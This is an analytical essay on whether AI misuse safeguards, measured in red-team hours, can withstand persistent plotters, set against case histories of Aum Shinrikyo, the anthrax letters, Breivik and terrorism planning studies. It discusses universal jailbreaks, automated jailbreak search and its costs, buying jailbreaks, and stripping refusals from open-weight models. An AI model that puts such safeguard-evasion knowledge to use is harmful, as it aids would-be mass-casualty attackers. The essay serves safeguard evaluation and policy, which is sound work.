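# How much attacker effort AI misuse safeguards must withstand: the persistence of mass-casualty plotters compared with the hours of red teaming

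## What it means to measure a safeguard in attacker effort

Companies that build general-purpose AI models try to stop those models from helping anyone prepare a mass killing. Anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help is called a misuse safeguard. To find out how strong a safeguard is, a company or an outside tester pays or invites people, called a red team, to break it and records how long they need, usually in hours. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one model whose safeguards on biological weapons took over seven hours of expert work to break.

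People who have planned mass killing have worked at it for far longer than red teamers spend testing a safeguard. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, worked on chemical and biological weapons for years before it released sarin nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed that work with the help of insiders.

The seven hours cannot be compared directly with those years. The seven hours are one specialist's working time on a single obstacle, while the years are the calendar time over which a whole organisation did all its work towards a weapon, including its failures. Aum also had no AI model and no safeguard in its way, so its history shows how long a group will pursue a weapon, but not how long it would have kept trying to get past a refusal.

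### What the safeguards do

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures that a hypothetical developer might combine. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. One of these measures is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests that would help with large-scale harm.

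Classifiers are separate models that protect the main one. An input classifier reads each request and rejects the harmful ones, and an output classifier reads the model's reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developer Anthropic, the output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway through. In automated tests, the system with classifiers refused over 95% of the attempts to get round it, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic has since described a successor that adds about 1% to the cost.

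Account bans target the user. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, staff review the record and report the user to the authorities. Identity checks at sign-up make it harder to return under another name. Patching limits how long a successful attack stays useful. Every 24 hours, the developer gathers attacks that its classifiers have caught, that people have posted online or that someone has submitted for a bounty (a reward for each reported break), and retrains the model and the classifiers on them.

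All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own machines. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. As AISI notes, a user can then cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the classifiers, and the developer cannot patch the downloaded copy.

### Jailbreaks, and why testers look for universal ones

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks produce one harmful answer and then fail on the next question. These are of limited use to someone building a weapon, because a weapons project has many steps, runs for weeks or longer, and raises questions throughout.

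Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if its answers meet three conditions. They must be reliable, because a beginner cannot check them. They must cover the great majority of the questions that arise, and they must be detailed and specific, beyond general knowledge. A jailbreak that gets such answers across a whole domain is a universal jailbreak, and it in effect removes the model's safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at AISI, likens it to a recipe that a person can reuse.

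Each test defines a "universal" jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten of their test questions, with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

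The same model can fail under one definition and pass under another. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Klempner (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a researcher jailbroke it within two days and obtained answers on explosives and dangerous chemistry. In mid-July, Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 candidate jailbreaks against the model and found no universal one. Both results can be true because Klempner describes some answers that one researcher obtained, while Timm and colleagues measured a success rate across a domain and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Anthropic may also have changed the safeguards between the two reports.

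Universality is a reasonable test for long projects but a weaker one for short ones. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to do great harm. In Sharma and colleagues' test, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants did extract some harmful information. That might be enough for someone who is stuck on only one step.

### The effort budget

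An attacker's effort budget is the time, money, skill and people he is able and willing to commit before he gives up. The evasion effort is the share of that budget used to get past safeguards, and the rest goes to the weapon. In these terms, a safeguard works when evasion uses so much of the budget that too little remains for the weapon, or when the attacker foresees how much effort evasion will take and stops.

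A plotter who works twenty hours a week for six months puts in about 520 hours. If he needs seven hours to get past a safeguard, as the expert did, that takes a little over 1% of his time. If he is a beginner who needs forty times as long, a figure chosen only for illustration, it takes 280 hours, more than half of his time.

Clymer and colleagues plot the hours a red teamer spends evading safeguards against the number of harmful requests answered. They also convert other obstacles, such as account bans, into hours. Bans are simulated in their main test. The developer tells the red teamer that he would have been banned and adds time to his score, and a second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks. They then use the resulting curve in a model of uplift, which is how much the AI increases an attacker's chance of success or how much time it saves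 him.

The four parts of the budget can also substitute for one another. Money can replace time and skill if somebody sells working jailbreaks, so Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Their novice has little or no experience in the weapon's field and less than \$30,000. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search at about \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both leading models. Both sums are under 1% of that \$30,000 limit, but they apply to someone who already has the testers' toolkit. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a minimum cost for those models.

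Skill made a large difference in the same tests. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 combinations that experts put together from the same techniques.

### Four gaps between the two records

Planning time runs from the first known preparation to the attack or arrest, including days when the plotter did nothing, whereas red-team time counts only work. A two-year plot might involve three thousand hours of effort or two hundred, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Red-team hours are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues had no time sheets for their bounty, so they estimated effort from usage logs, calibrated with participants' self-reports. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Davies, whose own team reports its results in hours, calls time "a pretty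 rough metric".

Those 4,720 hours are also a total across everyone who took part. Anthropic had invited 405 people. If all of them had contributed equally, each would have spent under twelve hours; if fewer joined, the average was higher. Four hundred people with a dozen hours each test a safeguard differently from one person with thousands. The group brings more variety, which Clymer and colleagues want in a red team, but many of its members will spend their hours on the same first ideas, while one person who stays for months can build on what he learned in the first week. Aum was also a group, so the same distinction applies to the plotters' effort.

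AISI's seven hours measured an expert's effort. The institute expects that a novice would need "far longer" to develop a similar attack, but gives no number. This gap is less reassuring than it sounds because a novice can build on other people's work. The safeguards of an earlier model in AISI's comparison took only ten minutes to break because the tester used a weakness that was already public. Clymer and colleagues point out that once a model is released, a far larger pool of people looks for ways around its safeguards, and many of them share what they find without wishing to hurt anyone. Experts also build tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. How much effort a novice needs therefore depends on what others have published by the time he starts, and on whether the developer has defended against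 it.

Most tests end at the first success, but a plotter needs his jailbreak to keep working. Clymer and colleagues point out that a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can run through the whole list of test questions in one sitting. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, because the project takes up the rest of his time, and the developer may have patched the jailbreak before he asks his next question. In this respect, red-team hours understate the effort an attacker needs, because he may have to find a new jailbreak several times. But patching depends on the developer learning of the attack, so a jailbreak that the attacker keeps to himself and the classifiers miss could last much longer.

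Access can also end for everyone at once. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from the model on 12 June 2026, and the company's understanding was that officials believed they knew of a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic shut the model off for all customers and restored it on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so even a working jailbreak was useless for nearly three weeks.

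### Two opposed positions

Some people who have studied these attackers, or who break safeguards for a living, doubt that a barrier measured in hours can stop someone who plans for months. According to Fox News, Danzig and colleagues found that persistence was key to Aum's success with sarin, and that even seemingly marginal groups can succeed with persistence and luck. They wrote that "terrorists need time," and Aum took that time. Davies, whose team tests safeguards, says it has broken every model it has tried, and that defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, who will use more sophisticated attacks as defences improve. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that Amy Chang, head of AI threat research at the technology company Cisco, thinks no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Timm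 and colleagues found that the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models, so an attacker who fails with one model can look for another that is easier to break.

This position makes a stronger case about what is possible than about what is likely. The testers who break every model are specialists. Aum is one case, and it also supports the other side. The cult was persistent, but its biological weapons programme was a failure, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

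The opposite view is that most would-be killers have little skill or patience, so each added obstacle makes some of them give up. Klempner, who works on trust and safety at Alice, a company that tests AI models, says that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles. Klempner gives no source for this rule. If it holds, a safeguard's effect depends on how much effort it adds relative to the whole project. Adding seven hours to 520 would deter about 1% of attackers, while adding the beginner's 280 hours would deter about a third. The rule therefore makes a safeguard valuable only if evading it takes up a large part of the work. But Klempner's article also reports that in February 2026 Alice's testers got dangerous, usable answers from several leading models through ordinary conversation.

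Detection and patching give this side a better argument, because they make a long plot harder to complete. Someone who needs a model's help for months has to get past the classifiers repeatedly. Each failed attempt can get his account banned or alert the police, and the developer has those months to fix the vulnerability. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to respond because a novice may have to spend several months on an attempt. They say a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. AISI claims less for safeguards. It accepts that they will not prevent all misuse, but values strong ones because they delay it, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

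The two sides largely have different attackers in mind. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model could add to the danger only by helping novices, whom they equate with lone attackers, so their case does not cover an organisation with Aum's staff and money. For a lone attacker, the dispute is about how many hours he really puts in, how much longer than an expert he needs to get past a safeguard, and how often he would have to do it again, all of which could in principle be measured.

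## Case histories of people who planned mass killing

Known plots to kill many people range from a few weeks' work by one man to five years' work by an organisation. Aum Shinrikyo's is the longest of those described here and the best documented. Many of the same leaders ran the cult's biological and chemical programmes, but only the chemical programme killed anyone. The case is therefore useful for studying what an attacker can achieve through effort.

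Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes comes from prisoners. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with and letters from the cult's former leaders, some of whom had been sentenced to death. The prison limited interviews to an hour and forbade recordings. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to talk. The researchers at first believed that the cult's factory had produced a little sarin, but withdrew the claim after further interviews.

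Even the number of attacks is uncertain. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* lists ten chemical attacks, while the cult's doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, listed twelve for Danzig and colleagues. Nakagawa pointed out that one could count the biological releases of 1990 as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, because the product did not work.

### Five years of biological work

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the 1980s, and by the end of 1989 it had about 4,000 members. That autumn Asahara decided to kill a lawyer who represented members' families. He asked which poison was the strongest, and a lieutenant answered that it was botulinum toxin. The cult had none, so its men killed the lawyer, his wife and their infant son by other means.

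In February 1990 the cult ran 25 candidates for parliament, spent about $7 million on the campaign and won no seats. Asahara then ordered Endo and three other leaders to obtain the bacterium that produces the toxin. Between March and July the cult released its product 20 to 40 times, at targets including the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks.

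The police, who knew nothing of the weapons, then stopped the programme in October 1990 by arresting three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. The arrested men spent about 50 days in custody, and the lawsuits and quarrels with neighbours that followed took up the time of the few people who worked on the weapons. The biological programme was idle until 1992. Danzig and colleagues could not find out what restarted it, but Nakagawa told them that everything the cult did depended on Asahara's mood.

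Endo now turned to anthrax. In the summer of 1993 the cult probably released it ten to twenty times from trucks in Tokyo, as well as from one of its own buildings, and again harmed no one. Scientists who analysed a sample years later found a harmless vaccine strain. After neighbours complained about the smell and police came to ask questions, the cult moved the work to its compound near Mount Fuji. Endo then went back to botulinum toxin, which the cult used without effect against two individuals and, on 15 March 1995, at a Tokyo subway station.

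The cult persisted but was rarely patient. When a European company needed two months to deliver a piece of equipment, Asahara told his followers to build their own, and theirs kept breaking down. Endo's team began bulk production without establishing that the product worked. Nakagawa did test the toxin on mice and found no poisoning, but some of the mice died anyway, so he thought the result was inconclusive.

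### The chemical programme

Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and a low rank in the cult. In June 1993 Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who led the cult's scientific work, asked him to look into chemical weapons. Tsuchiya says he thought they were for defence. He searched the literature in a university library, and about a month later had made a small amount of sarin.

The leaders then had followers build a factory, working around the clock, and declared it finished in September 1993. About a hundred people eventually worked there, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin. Hasty construction led to leaks and a serious accident in July 1994, the cult failed to recruit an experienced Russian engineer, and it shut the plant down that December. Tsuchiya and four helpers assigned by Murai went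 on making sarin in the laboratory.

The cult's first attacks failed. In November and December 1993 it tried twice to kill the leader of a rival religious movement. On the second attempt the truck caught fire, as one of its builders had warned Murai it would, and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning. An attack on another lawyer failed in May 1994. By June the cult had a better truck, and on June 27 it attacked housing in the city of Matsumoto for judges who were about to rule in a case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died and about 200 were injured. This was a little over a year after Murai gave Tsuchiya the assignment.

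On 1 January 1995 the press reported traces of sarin production near Aum Shinrikyō's compound. The cult's leaders ordered the stock destroyed, and the clean-up lasted until the end of February. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the cult's leader, Asahara, learned on 18 March that a police raid was likely and ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo. Two days later five men released it on the subway and killed 13 people. Police raided the cult on 22 March and arrested hundreds. Danzig and colleagues believe the attack would have killed more people if the cult had still had its earlier, purer stock. Members still at large tried a different chemical in April and May and injured four people.

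### Why years of work bought so little

If all hundred factory workers had worked full time from September 1993 to December 1994, they would have put in about 125 person-years. Tsuchiya and his helpers put in at most about six from October 1993 to the end of 1994. The factory therefore took up to twenty times as much labour as the laboratory, but all the sarin that killed anyone came from the laboratory. The comparison is a little unfair, because Asahara wanted far larger quantities from the factory. Still, it shows that effort can be a poor guide to results when the people in charge don't know how to do the work. Nakagawa thought that Murai and the other project leader lacked the skill to manage a plant of that size.

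*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) tries to explain why the programme failed despite the cult's impressive resources and dedicated personnel. According to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, the cult had about 50,000 members, most of them in Russia, and assets of more than $1 billion.

Danzig and colleagues answer by distinguishing explicit knowledge, which a person can get from books, from tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. They argue that a chemist of ordinary ability can make a chemical weapon from the literature, whereas growing and keeping an unfamiliar organism is more like a craft. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo had studied viruses but was now working with bacteria. A professor who had worked on anthrax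 told Danzig's team that even a skilled colleague had needed six months in a leading laboratory to master one technique that Endo may have tried.

Endo also had little chance of learning from his mistakes. A chemist can check a product quickly, but a biologist who gets no result may not know which of many steps went wrong. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others in the cult suspected the bacteria. To preserve secrecy, the leaders would not bring in an outside expert who could have settled the question. The cult's hierarchy also made mistakes harder to correct. Endo's programme survived its failures because he stood high in the cult, both for religious reasons and for the money he had raised. Tsuchiya, who was competent, was severely scolded when he protested in April 1994 against a poorer production method.

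This one case can't support a general law, because the better scientist worked on the easier weapon and the effect of skill can't be separated from the effect of the weapon. Danzig and colleagues accept that Tsuchiya's ability mattered, but think the difference between the two fields mattered more. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes the biological failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that other groups may be less inept. He also thinks that even if Endo had overcome the first obstacle, any one of several others would probably have stopped him.

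I think the case that persistence would have worked is much stronger for the cult's chemical weapons. Nakagawa believed that with a few more years, the cult would have been able to mass-produce sarin, and by 1994 it had corrected several of its mistakes. There is no similar evidence that Endo was getting closer.

Danzig and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a bomb-maker needs days to make a weapon, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. Tsuchiya's first success took about a month, which fits the rule. Endo worked for years without success, so the rule can only hold for people who already have the right skills.

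Tsuchiya found what he needed in a library, so an AI model's refusal would barely have hindered him. Endo had no one who could tell him what he was doing wrong without learning the secret. A model might do this for someone like him, so blocking help with failed attempts is at least as important as blocking the first instructions. We can't tell from Aum's history whether written advice could have made up for his lack of practice.

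### Smaller plots, with and without skill

Al-Qaeda's anthrax project was also short of skill, and its budget was tiny. Alan Cullison, a reporter who obtained one of the group's computers in Kabul, described the memos on it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). According to the memos, the plan dates from the spring of 1999 and had a starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second in command, first relied on a Pakistani government microbiologist, who produced no weapon. The group then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biological sciences. The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, reported in 2004 that Sufaat spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The US invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism*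 (2019) calls the effort "mildly serious", poorly carried out and without results.

The anthrax letters posted in September and October 2001 killed five people and made 17 ill. The US Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. Ivins had worked with anthrax for about two decades and had access to a government laboratory. The investigators highlighted about 30 hours that he spent there on evenings and weekends in September 2001.

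If prosecutors were right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, he needed only a few weeks to prepare because he had learned the necessary skills long before, in his job. Planning time does not include that learning. No court tested the case, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

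The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, used a far less dangerous organism in 1984 and wanted to make people ill, not to kill them. Their leaders hoped to keep enough voters at home to win a county election. About a dozen members took part, including a nurse who ran the commune's medical services. In September and October they poisoned food in restaurants, and 751 people fell ill, all of whom survived. The commune did not repeat the attack on election day, and investigators learned the cause only about a year later, when the leadership broke up. The plotters succeeded quickly with modest skills, though their task was much easier than Endo's.

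Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had served in the US Army and had no scientific training. The federal indictment dates the start of their conspiracy to 13 September 1994, 218 days before McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995. Nichols spent about eight weeks of that time in the Philippines. Estimates usually put the cost at around $5,000. A friend, Michael Fortier, knew of the plan and refused to help, but he did not warn anyone, and McVeigh went ahead without him.

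Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 with guns on the island of Utøya. He claimed to have planned for nine years, starting when a secret order was founded in London in 2002, but police found no evidence that the order existed. For part of that time he lived with his mother and played computer games for much of the day. The practical preparations that others could confirm began in 2009, when he registered a farming company as cover. The most intensive part lasted 79 days, from his move to a rented farm in May 2011 to the attack, or about 800 hours at ten hours a day.

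In Cologne, a Tunisian man and his German wife prepared an attack with the poison ricin. Prosecutors said the couple decided on the attack in the autumn of 2017, after the husband had failed to join Islamic State in Syria. Neither had scientific training. A foreign intelligence service noticed his online purchases, and police arrested him on 12 June 2018, before the couple had attacked anyone. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison and her to eight.

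### Planning time and working time

The person-years in the table are the number of people multiplied by the calendar time. They are upper limits, reached only if everyone worked full time throughout.

| Plot | Known preparation | People and training | Money | Person-years at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Spring 1990 to March 1995, idle from late 1990 to 1992 | A virologist, a doctor and other leaders; no reliable headcount | Not known separately | No basis for an estimate | No known casualties |
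| Aum, chemical | June 1993 to March 1995, after a brief start in 1990 | A chemist and four helpers; about 100 factory workers | $30 million for the factory | 6 in the laboratory, 125 in the factory | 8 dead in Matsumoto, 13 in Tokyo |
| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Spring 1999 to late 2001 | A microbiologist, then a biology graduate | $2,000 to $4,000 at the start | No basis for an estimate | No weapon |
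| Anthrax letters | Weeks, ending in October 2001 | One anthrax specialist, according to investigators | Little; employer's laboratory | About 0.2 | 5 dead |
| Rajneeshees | Some months, ending in October 1984 | About a dozen, including a nurse | Not known | No basis for an estimate | 751 ill, no deaths |
| Oklahoma City | September 1994 to April 1995 | Two army veterans | About $5,000 | 1.2 | 168 dead |
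| Breivik | 2009 to July 2011; from 2002 by his own account | One man without technical training | Savings and credit | About 2.5; 9 by his own account | 77 dead |
| Cologne | Autumn 2017 to June 2018 | A couple without scientific training | Not known | About 1.5 | Arrests before an attack |

Sustained technical work was rarer in these plots than their length would suggest. Aum's chemical programme did such work from the summer of 1993 to the end of 1994, and Breivik did it for his 11 weeks on the farm. By contrast, Aum's biological programme was idle for more than a year. Al-Qaeda's plan lasted more than two and a half years, but Sufaat's laboratory work took only several months of that. One of the two Oklahoma City plotters was abroad for a quarter of the plot.

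Red teamers spent 4,720 hours in Anthropic's bounty, or roughly 2.4 person-years at about 2,000 working hours a year. That is about twice the upper limit for Oklahoma City and close to the upper limit for Breivik's confirmed preparations. A large red-teaming exercise can therefore match the total labour that a small plot puts into its weapon, target and cover. Only an organisation such as Aum clearly puts in more, though the bounty's hours came from many people rather than one or two.

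### What plotters did when something blocked them

Endo comes closest to the attacker who simply keeps trying, but he persisted because his rank protected him, Asahara wanted results, and nobody knew for certain why the attacks had failed. According to CNAS, Danzig found Aum's return to biological weapons "striking". Accidents that injured or endangered members didn't deter the cult either. Al-Qaeda also persisted, by replacing its scientist.

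More often, plotters switched methods. Aum did so as early as 1989, when it wanted a toxin to murder the lawyer but had none. By August 1993, after the anthrax releases had failed, Asahara was giving chemical weapons priority. He had come to suspect that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end. He still let Endo continue the biological programme. In November 1993 the cult used both kinds of weapon against one man, and Danzig and colleagues suspect that Endo wanted a share of the credit.

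Breivik changed his methods at least twice. He travelled to Prague in 2010 to buy illegal guns, came home without any, and bought guns legally in Norway. He also told the court that he had planned several bombs, found the work harder than he expected, and settled for one bomb and a shooting. Bleek points out that Breivik's manifesto recommended biological weapons, especially anthrax, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. The husband in Cologne turned to an attack in Germany after failing to reach Syria. Some Rajneeshees later plotted to shoot a federal prosecutor, although this was a new target and not a second attempt at the first plan.

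These plotters mostly moved towards methods they could already use, which were often deadlier in practice. Aum killed 21 people with sarin in its two largest attacks, and none with its biological weapons. Breivik killed far more people with his guns than with his bomb. If a refusal turns an attacker away from a biological weapon, he may still be able to kill dozens of people another way. The refusal can still matter a great deal, because a working biological weapon could kill far more.

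A refusal also differs from Endo's failures. He lost years because he could not tell whether his product, his equipment or the weather was at fault. Someone whose request a model refuses knows at once that this route is closed. He can try to get past the safeguard, ask another model or choose another weapon the same day. The refusal denies him help, but it uses up little of the effort he is willing to make unless he tries to get past the safeguard.

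The invasion of Afghanistan ended al-Qaeda's anthrax work, and the husband's arrest ended the Cologne plot. Aum twice halted work for fear of the police, dismantling its facilities in 1990 and destroying its sarin in 1995. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure badly disrupted the cult but did not deter it. The cult returned to biological weapons after more than a year, and in March 1995 the prospect of a raid made it attack sooner, with a weaker weapon. These cases give some support to safeguards that detect and report users as well as refusing them. They also suggest that a warning or account ban without follow-up could give a determined group time to hide its work.

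All of this evidence comes from people who became famous because they killed or because the police caught them in time. Someone who reads about a weapon for a month, runs into difficulty and loses interest will rarely appear in a court record. Fortier appears in one only because McVeigh carried on without him. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters. The cases prove that some blocked plotters redirect their efforts, but we can't use them to estimate what share do. Klempner claims that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, and those dropouts are the people missing from these histories.

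## Datasets on how long attackers prepare

Several research teams have each measured how long dozens of attackers prepared, most of whom used guns or simple bombs. They typically took days, weeks or a few months, but a minority prepared for years. That minority matters most for chemical and biological weapons, because someone who wants to attack next week doesn't have time to make one.

### When a plot begins

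The same plot could last a few months or well over a year, depending on whether the researcher counts the early networking. *Pathways to Terror* (Freeman, Tucker and Merten, 2010) starts when the members of a cell meet and take up extremist ideas. It covers 23 cases, from the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985 to two foiled plots and a school shooting in 2007. Networking, training and a general plan usually came more than a year before the attack, and recruitment and fundraising six months to a year before. The plotters chose an exact target, obtained weapons and made their final preparations only in the last few months.

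The sample also leans towards elaborate plots. Freeman and colleagues chose well-documented cases and deliberately included large attacks such as those of 11 September 2001. In eight of the 23 cases, the group had attacked before and needed less time because it already had the people and the skills. The final stage still took these groups several months, and sometimes ten to twelve.

Silver, Simons and Craun (2018), in *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, measured from a later starting point. For the FBI, they examined police files on 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. They define planning to include the decision to attack, the choice of victims and the practical arrangements, while preparation covers only the steps taken to obtain weapons and equipment. They found some sign of planning in every case but could work out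 its length in only 34. Of those shooters, 26 (77%) planned for a week or longer. Only 46% of the shooters whose preparation dates were clear spent a week or longer preparing.

According to Police1, a news site for police officers, most of these shooters planned for less than two months, and the longest preparations took up to a year. The median planning time was therefore between a week and two months, and the median preparation time was at most about a week. Shootings in general probably involve less planning, since the FBI team left out attacks that looked spontaneous, such as fights that escalated. About a third of the shooters already had a gun, so they had little left to obtain.

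*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of terrorists who act alone. It records 198 variables for 55 people in Europe and North America, most of whom attacked before 2011. Like the FBI team, the researchers separated planning, which they defined as choosing a target and a method, from the practical work of getting weapons. On average, these activities began months or years before the attack or arrest, and people often got weapons before choosing a target. Only 11% of the attackers decided on violence spontaneously.

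Those dates are rough. When a source gave a range, such as six to twelve months before the attack, Schuurman and colleagues used the earliest likely date, which makes the plots look longer. One researcher coded all the cases, mostly from press reports, biographies and court documents, and had police files for only five. The team calls its timeline "suggestive".

### A few long plots raise the average

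The National Institute of Justice's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008) gives the fullest breakdown of preparation time by type of group. The institute, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, had a panel of experts examine some 60 attacks that took place in the United States over 25 years. The panel dated each known preparatory act, such as watching a target, stealing money or building a bomb. The table groups the panel's figures into longer periods.

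| Type of group | Attacks | Known acts | Last week | 8 to 30 days before | 1 to 6 months before | 7 to 12 months before | Over a year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 10 | 93 | 21% | 34% | 29% | 5% | 11% |
| Right-wing | 14 | 55 | 44% | 23% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Environmental | 29 | 80 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Left-wing | 6 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 59 | 236 | 48% | 24% | 21% | 2% | 5% |

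Nearly half of all known preparatory acts came in the last week before the attack, and one in twenty came more than a year before it. Because these are shares of acts rather than plotters, we can't tell from them how many people persisted for more than a year. The National Institute of Justice confuses the two when it writes that international terrorists typically began three or more years before an attack. Only 3% of their acts, about three in all, happened that early, and they could all belong to one plot.

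In a follow-up study, the institute found that international groups planned for 92 days on average and environmental groups for 14. It warns that a few very long plots distort these averages, and mentions Islamist extremists who spent years planning to destroy landmarks in New York. If ten international plots averaged 92 days and one of them lasted two years, the other nine averaged only about three weeks.

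Averages are even more of a problem in the next study. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) compares two types of attacker among 33 of the 55 lone actors. The 23 "autonomous" attackers had long been active in an extremist movement but chose to act alone. The ten "volatile" ones were impulsive, stayed on the edges of such movements and often had serious criminal records. The table gives the average number of months before the attack or arrest.

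| What began | Autonomous | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to attack | 30 | 16 |
| Preparation | 48 | 4 |
| Planning | 10 | 4 |
| Security precautions | 18 | 0.1 |

On these figures, the autonomous attackers began preparing a year and a half before they intended to attack anyone. This may be partly because some already owned guns and later decided to use them. Lindekilde and colleagues found that fewer than half acquired firearms specifically for the attack. The averages may also cover different people, because researchers could not date every step in every case. With so few cases, a single outlier also matters, since a man who began twenty years early would alone add more than ten months to an average over 23 people. The 48-month figure is therefore poor evidence that a typical autonomous attacker worked on his plot for four years.

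The contrast between the two types is more believable than the exact figures. Lindekilde and colleagues report that volatile attackers sometimes needed only weeks or days, and that most lone actors struck as soon as they had simple means. They did no formal statistical tests because the sample was small. The two types also differ in politics and geography. Nine of the ten volatile attackers were Islamists, many of them in Europe, while most of the autonomous attackers came from the American far right or anti-abortion movement. Easier access to guns in the United States could account for some of the difference.

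### Planning time is not patience

Planning time depends on the method a plotter chooses, so it sets only a minimum on the effort he was willing to make. Someone with a gun at home can attack within a day, even if he would have been willing to work for a year. Planning time is also only a minimum when the police arrest a plotter, because he might have continued for months.

For long plots, by contrast, calendar time can greatly overstate the work. The panel's ten international attacks involved 93 known acts, or about nine each over an average of 92 days, which is one known act every ten days. The plotters surely did more than investigators discovered, but the data in these studies can't be converted into hours of effort.

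Case selection adds a further bias. Schuurman and colleagues chose their cases mainly from an earlier list of 119 lone actors, taking those with the most information about preparation. This probably favours longer plots, because a man who plots for two years leaves more purchases, messages and witnesses than one who acts within a day. The 63 shootings in the FBI study had more deaths on average than the 97 the team left out. Like the case histories, the datasets leave out people who gave up before anyone noticed.

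### Why the patient few matter most

Suppose that, out of a hundred plotters, ninety would work on an attack for a month and ten for a year. If a weapon takes six months to make, only the ten can finish it. A safeguard that adds three months of work would add three times as long as the median plotter is willing to work, yet it would stop none of the ten. To stop them, it would have to add more than six months.

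The median becomes important again if a model makes the weapon much quicker to produce. If unrestricted help cut the production time from six months to three weeks, all hundred plotters could finish, and a safeguard that added two weeks would stop ninety of them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer needs to know how long the weapon takes to produce with the model's help before it can decide which plotters' patience matters.

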